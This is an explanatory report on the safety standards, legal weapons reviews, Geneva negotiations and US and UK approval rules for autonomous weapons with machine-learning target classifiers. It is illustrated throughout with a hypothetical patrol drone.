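The draft of ARP6983/ED-324, the aviation standard from SAE International and EUROCAE (a European standards body for aircraft equipment), treats a model and the data processing around it as one unit, the "machine learning constituent". It sets objectives for the training data and the learning process as well as the finished software. The SAE International and EUROCAE presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A classifier can therefore qualify if its errors stay within an agreed limit.

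The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, as the patrol drone's classifier does. It excludes information security and human factors. It also goes no higher than level C, so developers cannot use it where a model's failure would have the most serious consequences. By that reasoning, a classifier that alone decides whether to fire a missile would be too critical for this standard. Developers can sometimes lower the level by adding an independent safeguard, and the weapon lock would do this for attacks outside the area. But no simple program can check whether a vehicle inside the area is a bus, which is why the drone needs the classifier.

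In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026 the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A further report, on models that learn by trial and reward, has a target date of June 2027.

### Which standards bind a defence contractor

DeLuca and Vega note that a Pentagon instruction requires a programme's lead engineer to apply the method in MIL-STD-882E. The contract extends this duty to the company. If the contract names the standard but none of its optional tasks, only the definitions and general requirements apply. Britain's Defence Standard 00-056 is also made binding by the contract, and the ministry and the contractor can agree to remove or replace individual requirements. British projects that use AI must also follow a separate policy,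 JSP 936.

DO-178C, UL 4600 and ISO 21448 are civilian standards that defence programmes can use, but they bind a contractor only if the contract or a regulator requires them. ARP6983 is still a draft, so it cannot yet bind anyone. The UK Ministry of Defence encourages the use of civilian standards where possible, giving DO-178 and the car standard ISO 26262 as examples, but the contractor has to show that the standard suits the project and resolve any differences from the ministry's own requirements. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) recommends ISO 26262 for American programmes too, because MIL-STD-882E provides little detail on which measures suit which level of risk. ISO 26262 concerns faults in electronics, so it would help more with the patrol drone's processors than with its response to shadows.

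Civilian standards also have to be adapted for weapons, because a driverless car should never hit anyone, while a weapon is meant to destroy certain targets. Before engineers can apply a civilian standard to the patrol drone, somebody has to define which strikes count as accidents.

### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies software-related accidents, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Developers start from the conclusion that the system is safe and collect evidence for it. They notice supporting evidence more readily than contrary evidence, and a company that gets paid on delivery has little reason to look for problems.

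British experience gives this some support. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

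The usual response is to have the safety case assessed independently, as UL 4600 requires. An assessor with no stake in the patrol drone can ask what result would have changed the developers' minds, and whether they ran any test that could have produced it. The assessor also needs time, access and the authority to refuse approval. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off the work without checking it properly.

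The British standard guarantees only part of this. It gives the ministry's independent auditor reasonable access to the contractor's records, but only "if one is appointed". The contractor must have its own auditor, who mainly checks that the contractor followed its safety plan. The ministry's auditor judges whether the plan was any good. If the classifier comes from a foreign supplier, export controls may also prevent auditors from seeing the training images.

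Prescribed processes are open to the same bias. An engineer who wants the drone approved can obtain a lower criticality index by describing an operator's glance at a screen as an independent safeguard. A safety case at least sets out the reasoning so that critics can challenge it. A ministry could therefore pay the assessor to write the strongest possible case that the patrol drone is unsafe, starting with claim 4, and require the developers to answer it in writing before anyone accepts the risk.

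## What international law and agreements require states to check

A weapon that engineers have shown to be safe may still be unlawful to use. Most states have accepted a treaty duty to check whether each new weapon would be lawful to use. For more than ten years, governments have discussed in Geneva what else they should check when a weapon is autonomous.

### The duty to review a new weapon

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, binds more than 170 states. Under its Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a legal weapons review. If the law would prohibit every use, as it does for lasers designed to blind people permanently, the state may not field the weapon. If it would prohibit only some uses, the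 state can field it with restrictions. Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal, expected use, because soldiers could misuse almost any weapon.

Buyers have the same duty as manufacturers. An ally that orders the patrol drone cannot simply adopt the seller's conclusion, since the two states may have joined different treaties and may plan to fly the drone over different terrain.

The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye are among the states that have not joined the protocol, though the United States has reviewed its weapons under national policy since the 1970s. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic, unofficial transcript of the September talks in Geneva, records Ukraine's delegate saying that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some inside it have none. He described weapons review as an emerging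 standard of international law.

A review usually starts with a description of the weapon and its intended use. Lawyers then look for treaties that ban or restrict that kind of weapon, such as those on mines. Next they apply the general rules against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate by nature. For a rifle, the review can largely end there, because the soldier who fires it decides whom to shoot, and the legality of that decision is a separate question. The patrol drone's software handles part of target selection, so its reviewers also have to ask whether a commander could use the drone while distinguishing military targets from civilians, avoiding civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and taking feasible precautions.

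Article 36 does not specify a test method, a failure rate or a confidence level. It covers everything from rifle ammunition to torpedoes, so no single test would suit every weapon, and the states that negotiated it left the procedure to each government. It also does not require a state to publish or share its review, so outsiders depend largely on surveys to learn how states conduct these reviews.

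### Why the reviewer needs performance data

The law requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, this duty applies to each particular object, not to a category. Planners who know that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still check, as far as feasible, that the vehicle a sensor has detected is a launcher and not, for example, an ice-cream van.

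Nobody looks at the particular object before the patrol drone strikes it, so the commander can rely only on what the army knows about the valley and on how often the classifier is right. Sari (2026) argues that people and machines select targets in several stages, progressively narrowing a pool of candidates, so even a truly autonomous weapon does not automate the whole process. On that view, choosing a valley where only the enemy drives is part of selecting the target, and it can make up for some inaccuracy in the classifier. The reviewer still needs to know how often the classifier is wrong.

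Suppose the developers report a desert trial in which the classifier flagged 190 of 200 armoured vehicles and 2 of 2,000 civilian ones, so about 1 per cent of its alarms were false. The army also wants to use the drone over a valley road that carries roughly 5 armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian vehicles a week. If the classifier performs equally well there, it will flag on average 4.75 armoured vehicles and one civilian vehicle a week, and about 17 per cent of its alarms will be false. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the drone is lawful over open desert but not over the road in daytime. The reviewer would need both the trial results and the traffic estimate to support these conclusions.

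The law does not set a threshold for whether 1 per cent is low enough, so two reviewers could apply the same rules and disagree. One might accept it because the drone carries only two small missiles, and the other might refuse because the army could check each target with a video link at little cost.

A classifier with good test figures can also have a legal problem. Armies use armoured ambulances, which the law protects. A classifier that labels one an armoured vehicle is correct by its specification, so the strike would not appear in the failure rate. A tank whose crew has climbed out to surrender also looks much like any other tank from 300 metres up. The reviewer should ask the developers to train and test the classifier on marked ambulances as a separate class, or keep the drone away from places where ambulances operate. This is a validation problem, because the specification itself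 does not meet the legal need.

Early in development, there may be no finished classifier to test. Lawyers can then let the work continue on conditions. For example, they might require the developers to supply test results for buses and ambulances in evening light before anyone approves the drone for use.

### When an update needs a new review

Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon but does not specify how much an existing weapon must change to count as new. The CCW's draft of December 2025, the *Rolling text*, recommends that states review any modification with a "significant impact" on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Britain's delegate preferred "material" to "significant", saying it was more familiar in legal reviews, and the chair used it in his draft of 3 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia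 considered the clause unnecessary because an ordinary legal review covers it. Pakistan thought it mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon.

Some cases are clear under either word. If the developers of the patrol drone correct a fault in its battery gauge, lawyers have nothing new to examine. If the developers add artillery pieces to the list of targets, lawyers need to review the drone again because the change alters what it may strike. They also need to do so if the permitted flight is extended from two hours to ten, because the drone may then pass over more people.

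Retraining the classifier is harder, and the average error rate may be misleading. Suppose the developers run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recorded scenes. The old version gets 60 wrong and the new one only 30, but 5 of those 30 are buses that the old version correctly left alone. An engineer would probably welcome the update, but a lawyer should reopen the review because the drone has become more likely to attack one kind of civilian vehicle. Under a workable rule, testers would compare the two versions on every protected class before each release, and send the update to the lawyers if the new version does worse on any class or if the mission has changed. Most monthly updates would then not need a full review.

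### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The December draft from the GGE on LAWS opens with a warning that no part of it has consensus until the whole text does. It contains both prohibitions and recommendations, and most of its clauses on checking weapons are recommendations. States "should" conduct legal reviews, test weapons, train operators, reduce bias in data and use a list of measures to keep weapons under human control. They "must" have effective ways to investigate incidents afterwards. Legal reviews remain mandatory for parties to Additional Protocol I, because the draft's recommendations apply "in addition to their legal obligations".

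One prohibition comes close to requiring predictability. It forbids the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. On the natural reading, it must be possible both to anticipate the effects and to limit them. The patrol drone's two missiles limit its effects, but that would not be enough if shadows made it attack lorries in a way no operator could foresee. The drone on a random route could comply if every possible path over the valley was acceptable. The clause sets no threshold of its own and relies on existing law for the standard.

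The recommended measures are more concrete. They include limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, which engineers could build into the patrol drone and testers could check.

States should also ensure that an autonomous weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The patrol drone easily meets this requirement because its classifier is static and it cannot change its own patrol area. If the classifier learned in flight, it would be less clear what counts as a parameter. The drone's orders might still specify "armoured vehicles" while the classifier gradually came to accept lorries under that label. A clause that protects only the written order would not address this danger, so a later text should cover the criteria that the software actually applies. According to the United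 Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day of the September talks that it did not read the clause as ruling out functions within limits that a person had already authorised, including self-protection and navigation. On that reading, the drone could fire at a gunner who was shooting at it only if the commander had authorised this beforehand.

For testing, the draft recommends "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments. The chair explained in September that negotiators had changed the wording to keep battlefields from becoming testing grounds. He also found it unclear what makes a simulation realistic, and his revision left out the word "realistic". Australia and Mexico wanted it back. Mexico's delegate argued that tests should reflect the unpredictability of real combat, while Britain suggested requiring simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence might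 be enough. None of these versions sets a number of simulations, so an army could satisfy any of them with a few hundred simulated flights or a few million.

### How "predictable" and "reliable" left the text

The December draft does not mention predictability or reliability. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants in an online consultation the following month pointed out that earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing. Both words were back by the final session. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, thanked the chair for reinstating them along with traceability and explainability, which concern whether people can reconstruct and explain what a system did.

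Delegates then argued over whether the four terms had definite meanings. Russia said that it did not understand exactly what the concepts meant or how states would apply them. It offered to help define them, but said that it would have difficulty accepting them undefined. Later in the meeting, Pakistan said what each term was for. It said that people can judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful only if they can anticipate the system's behaviour (predictability) and the system behaves that way consistently (reliability). They can investigate afterwards only if they can trace and explain what happened.

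Several governments took a position between these two. Britain's delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" were common technical terms but had no distinct legal meaning, and proposed "sufficiently predictable". Australia and Singapore also wanted a qualifier. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of drone warfare than almost any other country present, called the requirement common sense because any responsible user would want a weapon to be predictable and reliable.

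On Thursday 3 September, the chair kept the disputed paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard its terms as agreed language in humanitarian law, and said he had added wording to explain them. The group adopted its report overnight on Friday without the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

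The words were therefore dropped twice, the second time after an open dispute. The reason is less certain. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states", including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text in general, but does not say who demanded this deletion. Much of the late bargaining took place in informal sessions. The most likely reason is the objection that Russia and others had already raised, that the terms had no agreed meaning. If so, the group could have defined the words instead of removing them, and Russia had offered to work on definitions.

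The deletion leaves existing duties in place. The United States had opposed a separate ban on weapons with unanticipated effects partly because, it argued, existing prohibitions already covered such weapons. But the adopted report lacks agreed wording that states could later use as the basis for a test or a failure rate.

### Other changes in the adopted report

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Change by September 2026 |
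|---|---|---|
| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | States "shall refrain" | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
| Design and development | States "must" take the rules into account | The adopted report no longer refers to either |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure "due regard" for them | The adopted report no longer refers to them |
| Modified weapons | Review changes with a "significant impact" | "Material" became the standard term in the 3 September draft |

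The chair said he removed the paragraph on manufacture because some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. He left the matter for future negotiations.

The group also changed its definition of an autonomous weapon, which is now a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together"; the December draft required them to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this could widen the duty of legal review. The old wording covered a component only if the weapon needed it to work, but the new wording might cover sensors and analysis software in a network merely because they could contribute to an attack. For example, if the unarmed patrol drone radios coordinates to an artillery battery and the guns fire on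 them without anyone intervening, a reviewer may have to examine the drone, the radio link and the guns as one weapon. That would close part of the gap left by the US directive, although *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that it is unclear whether the group intended this.

According to the chair's record, the group understood "specific group of targets" to mean a grouping that the people planning the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system chooses within it, the system is still an autonomous weapon. The patrol drone is therefore autonomous under the Geneva group's definition as well as the US one, and the homing missile fired at a known column of tanks probably is not.

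### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but the proposal failed. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The expert group will develop the text and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to A News.

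Many states supported binding rules, but not all. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC cites a call by 163 states in a United Nations General Assembly committee in October to negotiate an instrument. The three counts cover different groups and commitments, and none of these levels of support was sufficient because the convention decides by consensus.

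### Binding rules or existing law

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that time is short. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, says that armed forces are reportedly already testing and deploying these weapons, and that states should act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. The three organisations want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They expect that wide use without such rules would weaken civilian protection and accountability for unlawful attacks. At a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate said that states need legal clarity and should avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

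Russia told the same meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It believes autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Its delegate was concerned that several draft paragraphs misstated existing law. Türkiye, which opposes a binding instrument, wanted it on record that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data.

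Both camps accept that humanitarian law applies to the patrol drone. They disagree about whether general duties will lead to adequate checks when each government interprets them for itself. Two states could both review the drone honestly, with one requiring 299 clean flights over mixed traffic and the other accepting a supplier's demonstration over an empty range. Both could then declare it lawful under Article 36. This supports Austria's complaint about national interpretations, and Russia's reply that the law already applies does not really address it.

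A treaty based on the December draft would not fully meet it either, because even if negotiators replaced every "should" with "must", the second state could describe its demonstration as testing and evaluation. The treaty would add a duty to test, which would also bind states outside Additional Protocol I if they joined the treaty, and a common text that others could cite when criticising a poor review. To make the two reviews comparable, it would also have to require states to report their test conditions, number of trials and failures. States could agree on a format for these reports without revealing source code or first deciding whether the format should be binding.

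### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Some governments have made voluntary commitments outside the CCW. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, so it applies to the unarmed patrol drone as well as the armed one.

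The declaration is more specific about testing than the Geneva draft. Under it, states should give each system explicit, well-defined uses and rigorously test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. For the patrol drone, the defined use could be the one named in the developers' safety case, two-hour daytime flights over open desert. If a system keeps learning or updating, states should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration gives legal review as one example of the steps a state might take to comply with the law.

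REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in The Hague in February 2023. That summit's *Call to Action* warns that adopting AI too early, without enough research, testing and assurance, may cause unintended harm, and that adopting it too late may leave a country at a military disadvantage. The *Blueprint for Action*, from the 2024 Seoul summit, says that states need safeguards against malfunction to ensure that military AI is reliable, and that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace its outputs. The *Blueprint*, which about 60 states had already endorsed, contains much of the vocabulary that the Geneva group deleted in 2026.

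Agreement on these commitments has since weakened. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document, which again called for robust testing. The United States and China did not endorse it.

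## National rules for approving autonomous systems

No treaty is in place and fewer governments are endorsing voluntary commitments, so the checks on a patrol drone depend mainly on the country that buys it. Countries differ in who tests a new weapon, who can refuse it, who can waive the checks, and what they publish. The United States has published the most detail, mostly in Directive 3000.09.

### What American testers have to show

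The Department of Defense applies the same test rules to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how a service buys them. Testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, and is robust enough to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or ask an operator for input.

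The 2012 version made the stronger claim that the same measures would "ensure" these results. No test can do that, since a drone could complete even 299 flights without a failure by luck. "Sufficient confidence" is therefore more accurate, but the department does not attach a number to it. To show a failure rate below 1 in 100, an army could accept 69 flights without a failure or require 459. The testing section of the 2023 text still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

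The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon is not expected to reach the lowest possible risk by never firing. To determine what is acceptable, the under secretary for research and engineering must oversee "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The Geneva drafts contain no such thresholds. The directive does not give any either, and the department does not appear to have published any since.

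Tests must include repeated cyber tests and an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, such as two patrol drones raising each other's scores for a covered lorry. For weapons that use AI, testers must verify that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". This protects civilian vehicles such as buses only if the requirements cover them. Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data, for example to correct a dangerous error.

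### Retesting after a change

After every later change, testers check that critical safety features still work. The amount of testing depends partly on how the change affects the weapon's "operating states", the conditions it can be in. The patrol drone's states might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning home. If developers add a state in which the drone circles after losing its navigation signal, testers have to examine its behaviour in that state. If they change which states can lead to which others, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief operational tester, may require new operational tests of the whole system.

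This method suits programmed rules better than learned components. Retraining the classifier adds no state, and the drone can still pass from tracking to attacking, but different vehicles now cause it to do so. For a family in a minibus, that change matters more than an extra way of circling. The general duty to test changes still applies, but the specific triggers could miss the update most likely to cause a wrong strike. A revised directive could add a trigger for any change in the model's learned parameters.

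The service that owns the weapon also has to watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests. For the patrol drone, these might include the arrival of refugees or a new type of enemy decoy.

### The two senior reviews

Before formal development, the three senior officials examine the design and the plans. They verify, among other things, that the weapon's way of choosing targets accounts for risks to non-targets. The planned tests must show that the weapon is reliable enough, given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. The patrol drone, which could destroy a bus, would need to meet a stricter standard than a drone that only jams radars.

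The second review, before fielding, is worded more loosely in one respect. The tests must "assess" reliability under realistic conditions, but the officials' checklist sets no minimum result. A test report showing a failure rate of 1 in 20 would meet this requirement just as fully as one showing 1 in 1,000. The officials could still refuse the less reliable weapon, but only on their own judgement. They must also verify that developers have demonstrated rapid reprogramming and that somebody is monitoring the weapon's environment, data inputs and use.

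All three officials must approve a weapon, so any one of them can block it. They receive advice from a working group that includes representatives of the testers and the department's lawyers.

### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need a senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment
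- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

These weapons still need testing and a legal review. The third exemption is new in the 2023 text and, unlike the second, is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. Kallenborn, an analyst quoted by Breaking Defense, thinks it made armed robots easier to develop.

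An abort button would not exempt the patrol drone as long as it searches a valley for targets. But the Army could assign the same supervised drones to escort uncrewed supply lorries and let them attack any armoured vehicle that comes near. If a tank with a crew inside counts as equipment, the Army could then argue that the third exemption applies. The drone would not need a senior signature, although its classifier would be just as likely to mistake a bus for a troop carrier. The department expects the services to document any decision that a weapon is exempt, and the working group advises on such questions only when asked. Regional commanders need approval to use a fielded exempt weapon outside its exempt role.

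The deputy secretary of defence can waive a required senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or one of the under secretaries involved. The waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the weapon must still be tested and undergo a legal review. The directive does not limit how long a waiver lasts or require the department to announce it.

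### How often the reviews take place

In its first ten years, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons apparently never led to a senior review of a weapon. Lawfare cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through such a review. In May 2022 Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022).

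One explanation is that the services did not want any weapon that needed a review. Another is that they wanted such weapons but thought that policy prohibited them. War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by a former official from the office that rewrote the directive, supports the second explanation. The official describes the review as a simple checklist of existing rules and argues that myths about the directive have discouraged development more than the directive itself has. Contrary to one myth, the directive does not regulate research or prototypes, although a prototype that troops use in operations counts as fielded.

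After the 2023 revision, department officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed (DefenseScoop, 2023). Congress has since required a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The report goes to congressional committees, so legislators may know how many reviews have taken place even though the public does not.

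Observers disagreed about the purpose of the 2023 revision. An official quoted by Garamone called it "a clarification, not a major change". Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to make autonomous weapons easier to add to the arsenal. Both could be right, because clarifying a rule that people had mistaken for a ban makes the rule easier to satisfy.

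### The revision ordered in June 2026

By 2026 Congress and the Pentagon considered the directive out of date. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst said that its drafters had not foreseen how quickly the department would combine AI targeting with autonomous munitions. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that the government wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He expected future rules to distinguish between levels of risk and change more often.

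The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department until 3 September to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Three months after the deadline, no revised text was public, and there were no public reports that the department had issued one. Nobody outside the government can therefore say what the update will change, and the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy. A separate classified annex to the memorandum was also due on 3 September, so some of the new rules may never become public.

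The new directive has to be consistent with the memorandum, under which all AI that the national security agencies adopt should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. This definition leaves out the probability of failure, so it cannot by itself distinguish a drone that fails once in 100 flights from one that fails once in 10,000. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This could require some evidence of how the patrol drone's classifier behaves in snow, even if the Army has approved the drone only for the desert.

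A related order, which may matter more for testing, required the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI by 3 October. White House officials review these methods before any publication, which is to happen only "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

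Another clause requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Army could still build a remote shut-off into the patrol drone, but the manufacturer could not retain access to it. The clause followed a dispute earlier in the year between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Senator Elissa Slotkin argued at the May hearing that Congress, not private companies, should set the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had not legislated on the reliability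 of the department's AI models.

### Targeting doctrine and the "human in the loop"

In April 2026, officials approved another change, a revised Pentagon doctrine for choosing targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the doctrine, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine states that humans currently initiate actions, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also notes serious moral and legal dilemmas and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Although the document is unclassified, the latest public edition dates from 2018.

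Doctrine affects the approval of weapons indirectly. Before a weapon is fielded, senior officials check that its doctrine and training allow appropriate human judgement. If the doctrine requires people only to monitor, a reviewer could more easily accept a patrol drone whose operator watches 20 video feeds at once.

Asked about the doctrine, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Another official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, as its former drafters have repeatedly pointed out. These statements may describe current practice, but they create no legal or policy barrier to approving the patrol drone.

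### Fewer central testers and faster approvals

The US Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give itself and the defence secretary an assessment independent of the armed services. A major programme cannot enter full-rate production until the Director has reported on it. The Director can refuse a test plan, but a critical report does not prevent the weapon from being bought. A cheap patrol drone might not count as a major programme, in which case the Director would oversee it only if someone designated it for oversight.

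In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Director's office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, roughly half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The Director's legal duties did not shrink, and the department has since asked for far more money for autonomous weapons.

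The Pentagon's office for responsible AI is also short of staff. KJZZ reports that only three of the office's ten authorized posts were filled in February 2026, and that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Congressional auditors examined ten AI projects that year, and officials on six of them had identified risks in using their systems in operations.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends that testers help shape the plan for buying a weapon, that users give continuous feedback, and that engineers test repeatedly with digital twins, which are detailed computer models kept in step with the real system. According to GAO, the Defense Department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Involving testers early could shorten the process. For example, if a tester asks for pictures of ambulances in the training data before training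 begins, the developers don't have to start again later to add them.

Hegseth's September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons sets rules for approvals as well as limiting repeated safety and legal reviews. According to the announcement carried by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and give temporary or conditional approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. They must document any refusal and send it to the task force responsible for defence against drones. If they do not act within 30 days, the requesting unit reports this to the secretary's office. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth reissued the memo in November.

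These rules change the incentives of the person who signs. A refusal requires a written reason and draws senior attention, while the announcement does not require a written reason for an approval. An official who is unsure will therefore find it easier to approve. Requiring written reasons in both cases would remove the imbalance and take little extra time.

Approving officials also have to use test results and approvals from other services. ExecutiveGov describes this requirement as applying to commanders who face the same threat, but operating conditions can differ even when the threat is the same. Suppose a gun that shoots down small drones did well in tests at a remote desert base, and a commander wants it for a base beside a civilian airfield. Even if the enemy drones are identical, a larger share of the gun's alarms will probably be false at the second base, because light aircraft and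 police drones fly overhead. The desert results are still useful if somebody first compares what flies over the two bases.

Many counter-drone weapons probably fall under the exemption for defending bases, so they need no senior review either. Treating them differently from the patrol drone makes sense because they fire at equipment, usually close to the people they protect. Extending the same deadlines and presumptions to weapons that search for crewed vehicles would be much harder to justify.

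### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth has also reorganised who is responsible for uncrewed systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes his order to create a portfolio manager for them who reports directly to senior leaders. The manager's office coordinates counter-drone safety reviews with the task force. The National Law Review, in *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, expects the office to handle technology development and developmental testing, while a joint task force for autonomous warfare would handle operational testing, training and deployment.

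The office is also preparing the new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October. Sources disagree about whether the command needs a new law. According to the National Law Review, the president can create it under existing powers, but its planned budget and purchasing authority may require legislation. Support in Congress looked uncertain in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The project's leaders have written that the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

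The most important question for reliability is who would judge the operational tests. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority to conduct them, so the people who need a patrol drone, for example, would also decide whether it had passed. They would know the mission better than an outside tester and could run trials with the units that will fly the drone, but having a deadline and a budget to defend could bias their judgment. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could correct for this by examining the raw results, if the office still has enough staff to do so.

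### Britain

British rules define their scope by AI rather than by autonomy in weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons. It therefore covers the unarmed patrol drone, which the American directive leaves out. The American directive clearly covers a weapon like the Harpy, but JSP 936 does so less clearly because the Harpy follows programmed rules and does not learn from data.

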